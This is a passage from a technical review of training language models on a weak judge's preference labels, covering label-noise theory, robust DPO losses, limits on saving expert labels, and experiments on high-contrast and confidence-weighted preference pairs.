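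These figures limit what a panel can establish about one pair, but what a student can learn from many pairs depends on whether a judge's errors are correlated across pairs. If the errors are uncorrelated, each additional pair keeps adding information. But if they share a cause, such as a bias toward long answers, even a weak correlation limits how much more data can help. At $\rho = 0.01$, a dataset of any size is worth at most 100 independent pairs. No study of panels measures this correlation, so a finding of "two effective votes" isn't evidence for or against using a judge for training.

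### More labels or more pairs

A developer with a budget of 3,000 verdicts can collect one on each of 3,000 pairs or three on each of 1,000. For a test set, Dorner and Hardt prove that labelling more items once is better than labelling fewer items several times when the aim is to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. A majority vote of three independent labels raises a 60% judge's accuracy to 64.8%, which widens the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of 1.48. Testing on three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The gap never widens by more than a factor of 1.5 with three labels, however accurate the judge is.

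The full proof covers any odd number of labels but requires a sufficiently large budget. For small budgets, single labels consistently did better in a computer check of nearly five billion combinations of settings. The advice to use single labels doesn't apply when unlabelled items are expensive, when label errors favor the worse classifier, or when someone needs a classifier's exact accuracy and not just its rank.

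The evidence on training is more mixed. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on 12 datasets to which they had added random label errors. On a mushroom dataset with 60% accurate labels, relabelling the same 100 examples improved the classifier more than adding new ones. With 80% accurate labels and 50 examples, adding new examples worked better. When labels were 60% accurate and an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, buying five labels per example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

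Accuracy improved further when the extra labels went to examples where both the labels and the classifier were uncertain. This gave a mean accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly. In experiments with images of handwritten digits, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (*Quantity vs Quality*, 2022) also found that relabelling became more valuable as label noise increased.

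For fine-tuning language models, single labels on more examples may be better than repeated labels on fewer. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman that found this with realistic label errors. A new preference pair requires a prompt and two generated answers, which are cheap compared with a human verdict costing a dollar or more, so new pairs are usually the better purchase when people do the judging. When a small model is the judge, generating the answers may cost more than judging them, which makes extra verdicts on existing pairs more attractive. But relabelling with language models would gain less than the 2008 experiments imply, because the simulated labellers in those experiments erred independently. At the correlation that Kohli measured on MNLI, three judges are worth only 1.7 independent votes.

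### Why a weak judge saves few ground-truth labels

Sometimes a developer needs to know how good a model is, not only whether it beats another. In a method called prediction-powered inference, a cheap judge grades many answers and an expert grades a small random sample of them. The sample shows how far off the judge is on average, and subtracting that error from the judge's average grade gives an unbiased estimate of the model's true score. But the correction comes from the small sample, so it stays uncertain no matter how many answers the judge grades.

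Dorner and colleagues prove that with right-or-wrong verdicts and random sampling, no other unbiased method does better. Let $c$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth over the model's answers. The judge's help is then equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-c^2}$$

If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, $c^2$ is at most one half. The multiplier is therefore at most two, and the judge saves at most half the expert labels.

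Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The multiplier is 1.64. With a judge that is 65% accurate on both and a model that is right 70% of the time, the multiplier is only 1.08, so adding unlimited verdicts to 1,000 expert labels helps about as much as adding 80 more expert labels.

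On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with expert verdicts, the multiplier almost always stayed below two. The exceptions involved strong judges assessing much weaker models, or judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Larger multipliers are also possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model.

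The bound doesn't carry over to training because training doesn't need an unbiased estimate of the student's score. An evaluator needs expert labels to measure how generous the judge is, but generosity that is equal for all answers to a prompt has no effect on DPO or GRPO. The theorem also doesn't limit how much a student can improve without expert labels. The 65% judge is nearly worthless for estimating a score, but it can still supply usefully more right labels than wrong ones.

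The limit applies again when the developer wants to measure how much the student has improved. The theorem covers students that have overtaken their judge, so measuring such a student's true score takes at least half as many expert labels as it would without the judge.

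## Learning from preference labels that are partly wrong

Training on a weak judge's verdicts means fitting a model to data in which perhaps a third of the labels are wrong. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s. If the errors are random and affect fewer than half the labels, a learner can still find the right rule, but it needs more data. The guarantees weaken as the errors become less random.

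### The price of random errors

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the standard analysis. In its example, a new customs official searches every traveler at first to learn what smugglers look like. Each search gives the wrong result with probability η, whoever the traveler is. The official has a list of $N$ candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest search results.

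Suppose a rule is wrong about a fraction $d$ of travelers. It disagrees with a search result when the rule is wrong and the search is right, or the other way round, so its disagreement rate is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

For the true rule, $d = 0$ and the rate is η. As long as η is below one half, every other rule has a higher rate, so the errors don't change which rule fits best, but they do make it harder to identify. With η = 0.3, a rule that is wrong about 10% of travelers disagrees with 34% of the results, while the true rule disagrees with 30%. With perfect searches, the gap would be ten percentage points instead of four.

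The random error in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap that is $1-2\eta$ times as wide takes $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples. A standard bound on random error then gives a sample size that is large enough to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule that is wrong about at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of travelers:

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

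| Wrong labels | $1-2\eta$ | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 35% | 0.3 | 11 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

A judge with 65% accuracy therefore needs about 11 times as many pairs as a perfect one. Improving a judge saves the most data when its accuracy is near chance. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% cuts the data needed by a factor of four, while raising it from 90% to 95% saves only about a fifth.

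The theorem guarantees that the data contain enough information, but not that there is a practical way to extract it. Angluin and Laird also prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for a very simple family of rules, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### What flipped labels do to DPO

The same factor appears in DPO. Let $m$ be the student's margin in favor of the truly better answer, which is $\beta$ times the difference in $g$ between the two answers. A correctly labelled pair pushes $m$ up with strength $\sigma(-m)$, and a flipped pair pushes it down with strength $\sigma(m)$. The average push is

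$$(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-m) - \eta\,\sigma(m) = 1 - \eta - \sigma(m)$$

At the start of training, $m = 0$ and $\sigma(m) = \tfrac12$, so the average push is $\tfrac12(1-2\eta)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for clean labels. Random flips therefore keep the direction of the expected first step but multiply its size by $1-2\eta$. With a judge that is right 65% of the time, $\eta = 0.35$, so the expected first step is 30% as large as it would be with clean labels.

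As the margin $m$ grows, the correct labels push it up less and the flipped ones push it down more. The two effects cancel when $\sigma(m) = 1-\eta$, which at a flip rate of η = 0.3 is a margin of 0.85. With clean labels and a definite better answer, the margin would keep growing.

Often there is no definite better answer, and careful labellers would prefer one of the two with some probability $p$. Flips turn this into

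$$p' = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show that the best solution to the DPO loss reproduces $p'$ instead of $p$. If $p = 0.9$ and η = 0.3, then $p' = 0.66$. Since $p'$ is above one half whenever $p$ is, the preferred answer stays the same, but its lead over the other falls from 2.2 to about 0.7.

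Large leads shrink more than small ones. At η = 0.3, a true lead of 0.5 becomes 0.20, a lead of 4 becomes 0.81, and no lead can exceed 0.85. The student still learns which answer is better, but it learns much less about how large the difference is. A developer can offset some of the shrinkage by lowering $\beta$, which lets the student move further from the reference model for the same margin, but this doesn't restore the distinction between narrow and clear wins.

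### Correcting the loss

Someone who knows η can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out the correction for classifiers, and Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied it to preference pairs. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. Robust DPO minimizes

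$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \eta\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\eta}$$

At η = 0.3, the robust loss is 1.75 times the loss on the given label minus 0.75 times the loss on the reversed label. For a pair with a loss of 0.40 on the true label and 1.11 on the wrong one, the robust loss is −0.13 if the given label is right and 1.64 if it is wrong. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these average to 0.40, the loss on the true label.

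The correction also restores the size of the first step, because every pair now has 2.5 times the effect on the student. This includes the flipped pairs, so the bias disappears but the noise remains. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified student and a reference model that already produces a good range of answers, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO with clean labels, the same factor as in the 1988 result.

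In ordinary DPO, a pair loses its influence once the student ranks it as labelled, but robust DPO gives every pair a weight of at least $\eta/(1-2\eta)$, however well the student already fits it. A large network that can fit each pair separately can therefore reduce the loss without limit, even on pairs whose labels are flipped, so something other than the loss has to stop it.

Wang and colleagues derive a different correction that avoids this. With $\Delta$ for the margin as labelled and $a = \eta/(1-\eta)$, their loss is

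$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}$$

The gradient of this loss shrinks both for pairs that the student already ranks as labelled and for pairs that it ranks strongly the other way, which are the most likely to be mislabelled. The drawback is that a correct label also loses its influence if the student has become confident of the wrong answer. In theory, overestimating η does no harm with this loss, provided every pair has a definite better answer.

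Robust DPO needs a value for η, which people tune in practice. On a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. Yet Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in that dataset are wrong. The value of η that works best for training evidently isn't a reliable measurement of the error rate.

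Angluin and Laird estimate the error rate η from the lowest rate at which any rule on their list disagrees with the labels. This works because the list is limited, whereas a large network can memorize the labels and disagree with none of them. A simpler method is to have experts check some of the judge's verdicts. If the experts are right, a random sample of 400 pairs gives the error rate to within about five percentage points.

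### Errors that are not evenly random

A judge that marks single answers as right or wrong may approve wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones. Suppose it approves 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. An answer with only a 20% chance of being right then has a 50% chance of approval, so a classifier trained on these labels would accept anything above 20%. The ranking survives, because the chance of approval still rises with the chance of being right. Natarajan and colleagues prove that giving different weights to approvals and rejections puts the cut-off back at 50%, as long as the two error rates add up to less than one. In this example rejections are more trustworthy and get a weight of 0.65, against 0.35 for approvals. (The same asymmetry affects rewards in reinforcement learning.)

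A judge comparing two answers can be biased toward whichever comes first, but randomizing the order turns this bias into ordinary noise. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time when the second answer is better and 10% of the time when the first is better, its error rate under random ordering is 25% for every pair.

A more realistic model, called Massart noise, lets each example have its own error rate, as long as none exceeds a limit below one half. The true rule still fits best, and the amount of data needed is well understood, but the computation becomes difficult. Much of the research concerns halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), until recently no known efficient method was guaranteed to get below 49% error, even when each label had at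 most a 1% chance of being wrong.

*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) presents an efficient algorithm whose error comes arbitrarily close to η, the upper limit on the chance that any given label is wrong. That error can still be far above the lowest possible. If 95% of the examples have perfect labels and the rest have labels that are wrong 30% of the time, the true rule disagrees with 1.5% of labels, but the algorithm guarantees only an error of about 30% or less. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives strong evidence that no efficient method can do much better on every possible dataset. These results concern the worst case, so ordinary training on ordinary data may do considerably better.

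The problem is worse if the judge is wrong more than half the time on some kind of question. Angluin and Laird give a small example that also applies to judges. Suppose 10% of pairs concern a subject on which the judge is wrong 60% of the time, and on the rest it is wrong 48% of the time. Overall, the judge is right slightly more than half the time. But the rule that best fits its labels reverses the true preference on the first subject, and more data only makes the student more confident in the reversed preference.

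In the harshest noise models, an adversary corrupts the data. Under malicious noise, the adversary gets to replace each example with anything, with probability η. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, explain that in both models no learner can achieve an error much below η, because the adversary can make a wrong rule fit as well as the true one, however much data there is. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the known result that no learner can guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise once η reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. No learner can therefore guarantee an error below 43% with 30% malicious noise, whereas enough data can bring the error as close to zero as desired when 30% of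 labels are flipped at random.

| Kind of error | Does the true rule still fit best? | What unlimited data can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, one rate below ½ | Yes | Any accuracy |
| Different rates for right and wrong answers | After reweighting | Any accuracy, if the rates add up to less than 1 |
| A different rate for each example, all below a limit under ½ | Yes | Any accuracy in principle, though efficient methods may stop near the limit |
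| Above ½ on some examples | No | A faithful copy of the judge's mistake |
| Chosen by an adversary | Not necessarily | Error stays near η or above |

### Learning the pattern, then memorizing the mistakes

All these results are about which rule fits the labels best. A large network has enough parameters to memorize every label, so its best-fitting rule reproduces the wrong ones too. Yet such networks usually learn the general pattern first, and the DPO formulas help explain why.

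A training set might contain 1,000 pairs that teach the same lesson, such as preferring a real source to an invented one, with 300 of the labels flipped. At the start of training, each pair pushes the model toward the answer labeled better with a strength of 0.5. The 700 correct labels and 300 flipped ones push in opposite directions on the feature that all the pairs share, which leaves a net push of 200. Details unique to one pair, such as its exact wording, get only that pair's push of 0.5. The model therefore learns the shared lesson much faster than the details of any one pair.

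The student stops learning from the shared feature when the margin reaches 0.85. At that point, each of the 700 correct pairs pushes with a strength of 0.3 and each of the 300 flipped pairs pushes the other way with a strength of 0.7, so the pushes on that feature cancel. The pairs still push on their individual details, and the flipped pairs do so more than twice as strongly. From then on, the student mostly learns exceptions, in which some particular wording makes the invented source the better choice. If new answers resemble those exceptions, the student's accuracy on them falls.

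This is a reason to stop training early, ideally when accuracy on held-out pairs peaks. If the judge's errors are random flips, the same weak judge can label the held-out pairs, because its labels still rank the better version of the student first on average. The drawback of stopping early is that the student may not yet have learned a rare pattern that appears in only five pairs, since such a pattern looks much like an exception.

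Im and Li prove a guarantee for this early phase. They assume that training ends while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, and that the prompts form two clusters that call for opposite answers. Error on new prompts then stays near zero as long as η is below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, where $N$ is now the number of examples. Apart from the logarithm, this is the $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ rule again. The guarantee allows less noise when the clusters are looser. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell as they flipped more labels, and it fell faster on some datasets than on others, which fits this pattern. But the theory assumes each answer is a single token, or word fragment, so we can infer little from it about long answers.

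### Adding errors on purpose

Experiments that flip a known share of labels show how much damage random errors do. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of movie reviews, with a separate sentiment classifier as the ground truth. They built 10,000 training pairs with clear differences in sentiment and flipped each label with probability 0.4. The table gives the mean sentiment score of the trained model's reviews, where 1 is best. Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds a share η of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it.

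| Labels and loss | DPO | PPO with a learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss repaired all the damage in DPO and most of it in PPO. But the task was easy, and the researchers knew the flip rate because they had set it. With real human preferences and a 7-billion-parameter student, the gain was smaller. Ordinary DPO improved the student's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 45.8%, and robust DPO improved it by 51.2%.

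Random flips did more harm in a broader test. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares students trained on flipped labels with one trained by DPO on the original labels. A reward model graded their answers to 2,000 general prompts, and a score of 50 means the two students are equally good. Students trained with ordinary DPO scored 45.9 when 10% of the labels were flipped and 34.5 when 30% were. Because the comparison is with another trained student, the one trained on flipped labels may still have improved on its starting point.

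The paper's own method uses the student's margins to find pairs that look mislabelled and gives them less weight, whereas Afzali and colleagues weight pairs by the judge's confidence. Trained on flipped labels, the paper's method averaged 54.1, which was better than ordinary DPO on the original labels. But at most half of the pairs it flagged as flipped had been flipped, and it also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than countering the added flips, perhaps from countering errors already in the data.

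Experiments that flip labels at random measure the effect of additional noise, because the original labels already contain errors and even the "clean" student used for comparison has learned from them. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips 20% of all labels at random, 35% end up wrong, because some flips correct a mistake.

### Correcting each label separately

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct label errors whose rate varies from answer to answer. Each label marks a single answer as good or bad. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped each of the others with a probability that depended on the answer. One network estimates two error rates for each answer, the chance that a good answer is labeled bad and the chance that a bad answer is labeled good. It learns these rates by making the corrected labels match the clean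 ones on similar answers. A reward model then trains with Natarajan's correction, using each answer's estimated rates.

The team measured how closely the reward model's scores fit clean test labels with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. On HelpSteer, one of three datasets, R² was −0.19 without correction, 0.10 with a single error rate for all answers and 0.34 with separate rates. Across the three datasets, using a single rate achieved between a quarter and just over half of the gain from using separate rates. The uncorrected model did badly even though training could stop early when performance on held-out data stopped improving. Early stopping works for random flips, but it did not prevent the poor fit here because the held-out labels contained the same kind of errors as the training labels.

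R² penalizes a model whose scores are too close together, even if it ranks answers perfectly. Closely spaced scores don't hurt GRPO training, so the students' results are more useful evidence. Pan and colleagues used reward models trained on a safety dataset to train two 8-billion-parameter students with GRPO, then scored the students' safety on three tests. Each cell below gives the Qwen3 student first and the Llama 3.1 student second.

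| Correction | Reward model's R² | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67, 0.52 | 0.29, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.46 |
| Best of four rival methods | 0.77 | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.54 |
| CleanRM | 0.80 | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.75, 0.58 |

Across all six reward models, the better the model fit clean labels, the safer its student was, on every test and for both students. This relationship is much tighter than the one Malik and colleagues found between benchmark scores and PPO results, probably because these models learned from the same data and differed mainly in how they handled its errors, as in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. The results don't include a student trained on clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the damage from label errors remains.

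### A real judge does not flip coins

The main objection to applying this theory to weak judges is that their errors aren't random flips, which are as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones. If a judge errs mostly on close pairs, as some of the evidence on agreement suggests, its mistakes do less harm than the same number of random flips. But a judge may also err whenever some feature is present, and then the $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ rule greatly understates the harm. Suppose two judges are each right 65% of the time, but one errs at random and the other always prefers the longer answer. With 11 times as much data, a student trained on the first judge's labels learns what a good answer is, while a student trained on the second's learns a more precise preference for longer answers.

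Methods designed for random label noise can make results worse when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels were flipped depending on the answers' length, which taught the model to prefer shorter answers. Once 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr.DPO, a method for handling noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates the chance of a flip from features of each pair, which should help if those features include the ones that predict flips.

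A developer can check for this kind of error before training. The expert-checked pairs used to measure the judge's error rate also show where the errors fall, and a simple classifier can test whether length, style or subject predicts them. If nothing predicts the errors, the rule gives a reasonable estimate of how much extra data the developer will need to make up for them. If length predicts them, more labels from that judge won't help.

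## Building pairs that a weak judge can order

A judge that is unreliable on close pairs may be accurate on pairs with a large gap in quality, so a developer can get better labels by changing the pairs instead of the judge. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with true quality in place of the scores. It picks the better of two answers 62% of the time when they are half a point apart, and 88% of the time when they are two points apart. Learning from the close pairs takes about 17 times as much data as learning from perfect labels, by the $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ rule, while the distant pairs take only 1.7 times as much.

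Pairs with a wide gap in quality are easy to produce because preference training doesn't require good answers. What the two answers share largely cancels out of the DPO loss, so the student learns from their difference. A developer can therefore use two mediocre answers, or deliberately worsen one, as long as the order is clear. This doesn't work for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answers it is given, so mediocre answers produce a mediocre model.

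### Three headings preferred to two

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can improve by training on pairs of answers that are no better than what it already writes. The difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta, is enough to guide the improvement.

The simplest test defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program can count. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to write answers with an exact number of headings. They then trained the same model on about 16,000 examples. Before training, it wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

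| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings made it write fewer headings, as one would expect. When it was instead trained with DPO to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81. Controls with reversed pairs and tied pairs rule out the possibility that DPO on this data produces headings whatever the labels are.

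The student can learn from these pairs that more headings are better, but not how many are enough. In one published example, the trained model put nearly every word in bold. When the pairs provide only an order, something else has to limit how far the student goes.

Geng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with general quality. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, so no chosen answer could be better than what the student already produced. Its average over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain would mean little alone, but the drop when the preference was reversed makes it more convincing.

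### Model size as the judge

The large-scale test used Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same student that Malik and colleagues trained in their comparison of judges. Its developers had built their preference data by having 22 models, some much larger than the student, write answers and GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one. The judge was the rule of thumb that the larger model's answer is better, applied without reading either answer.

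| Preference data | Student's average over 11 tests |
|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same 3B and 1.5B answers, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| The original data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on these tests, about the same as the student before training, and GPT-4o rated its answers at 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for the chosen answers in the original data. The student trained on these weaker answers still scored 63.4, which is 0.4 points higher than with the original data. That score is the best of five runs with different random seeds, so the safe conclusion is that the two datasets were about equally good. A second student, OLMo 2 7B SFT, had a similar result, rising from 50.0 to 55.0 with the weaker pairs and to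 54.8 with its developers' own data.

GPT-4o's labels matched the ordering by size on 80.5% of the pairs and reversed the rest. The student trained on those labels still scored 62.9, half a point from the student trained on the size ordering. Nearly all of that difference came from AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, and the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. On the other ten tests, the two students averaged 66.1 and 66.2.

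This judge is nearly useless as an evaluator. It can't rank two answers from the same model, and a developer can't use it to measure whether the student has improved. It works for training because the developer built every pair to contain the one kind of difference it can detect.

### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues next made 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the chosen answer. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale, which gave an average quality difference for each dataset.

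The student's results improved as the difference grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tulu 3 data fell on the same curve, although its makers built it completely differently. The results probably levelled off partly because labels on widely separated pairs are already mostly right, so a wider gap corrects few of them, and partly because a very bad rejected answer trains the student to avoid mistakes it no longer makes.

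The quality of the chosen answers also mattered until they were about as good as the student's own, after which better answers added little. Answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scores 11 points below the student on the tests, produced smaller gains than the difference in quality would predict. Imitation helped the student only when the answers came from a stronger model, and even imitating the 72-billion-parameter model helped less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter one.

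Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. During training the student became less likely to give either answer. DPO allows this because its loss falls as long as the rejected answer loses more probability than the chosen one. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid answers much better than its own. But answers from such strong models are probably close in quality, and if so, ranking them by model size would put many pairs in the wrong order. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

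### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that makes yes-or-no predictions from a weighted sum of each example's features. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Two teachers answer each question, and training makes the better teacher's answer more likely and the worse teacher's less likely.

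When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel exactly, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average it moves away from the worse teacher's direction and towards the better teacher's. Any mistake that the teachers share drops out, even if both make it all the time. The student's accuracy starts to rise if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, n$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles between the ideal direction and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means chance. The number $n$ measures how far the teachers' unshared errors line up with errors the student already makes. Nothing in the condition requires either teacher to be better than the student.

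For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The left side is then about 0.10, and training helps if $n$ is below about 0.12. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, which keeps $n$ close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

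But the improvement can be tiny. If $n$ is exactly zero in this example, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Training for much longer lowers it towards 57%, the accuracy of a model based only on the difference between its two teachers. The theorem explains why weak pairs can help at all, but it can't account for a gain of six points on Tulu. It also assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, whereas real language models tend to make the same mistakes. A shared error does no harm if both teachers have it, but it does if only the student and the better teacher have it.

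### From experiment to recipe

The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for Olmo 3, its family of fully open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages of post-training: imitation, DPO on what it calls high-contrast pairs, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage brought gains, and reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after imitation.

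*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO data for the 7-billion-parameter chat model. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. A further 10,000 pairs came from longer conversations. The Olmo developers deliberately used both size-ordered and judged pairs. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), they found that the two kinds complement each other and that neither is strictly better.

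Other developers have since reused the data, sometimes with difficulty. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, which again match responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B. At first, this training made the model less accurate. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, and its training included a mechanism to keep those subnetworks equally busy. When the developers switched this mechanism off during DPO, the same pairs improved the model. Correctly ordered pairs may therefore not improve a model if other parts of its training interfere.

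### Keeping the pairs the judge is sure about

A developer who already has a collection of pairs can't choose who wrote the answers, but can select which pairs to use, for example based on the judge's confidence.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) began this line of work. As Afzali and colleagues describe the method, a small language model first trains with DPO on a modest set of human-labelled pairs. For each remaining pair, a program compares how much this training raised the probability of each answer and labels the one with the larger increase as chosen. A larger student model then trains on these labels. Tao and Li found that even OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, supplied labels that sometimes matched or beat human ones.

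Afzali and colleagues used the same plan but turned the small model into a reward model. On a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, this raised OPT-125M's agreement with human labels from 52.1% to 63.8% and halved its training time. Replacing a half-billion-parameter Qwen labeller with one 14 times as large raised average agreement over three datasets only from 62.5% to 65.7%.

They then trained students on only the pairs with the largest gaps between the labeller's two scores. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the student's answer after preference training above its answer before, averaged over three sets of prompts. OPT-125M labelled the pairs for the OPT student, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B labelled those for the Qwen student.

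| Training pairs | OPT 1.3B student | Qwen 2.5 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| All, with the small model's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| All, with human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

Throwing away 70% of the data helped. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the 300 pairs it is most confident about and on 55% of the other 700. Across all 1,000 pairs, correct labels are expected to outnumber wrong ones by 250, with a standard deviation of about 30. With only the 300 confident labels, the expected lead falls to 180, but the standard deviation falls to 14. Discarding the other 700 labels therefore removes proportionally more noise than signal.

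Any cut-off is arbitrary, though, and the best one differed between datasets. Afzali and colleagues therefore prefer to keep every pair and multiply its loss by a weight

$$C = 2\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - 1$$

where $r$ is the labeller's score. The weight is 0 when the two scores are equal, 0.46 when they are one point apart and 0.96 when they are four points apart. The formula has a natural reading if the labeller is well calibrated, meaning that labels it gives an 80% chance of being right are in fact right 80% of the time. The weight is then $1-2\eta$ for that particular pair, the same factor by which random flips shrink DPO's first step. In the example of 1,000 pairs, such weights do slightly better than keeping only the top 300. In the paper's six comparisons they averaged 72.3%, against 68.5% for the top 30%.

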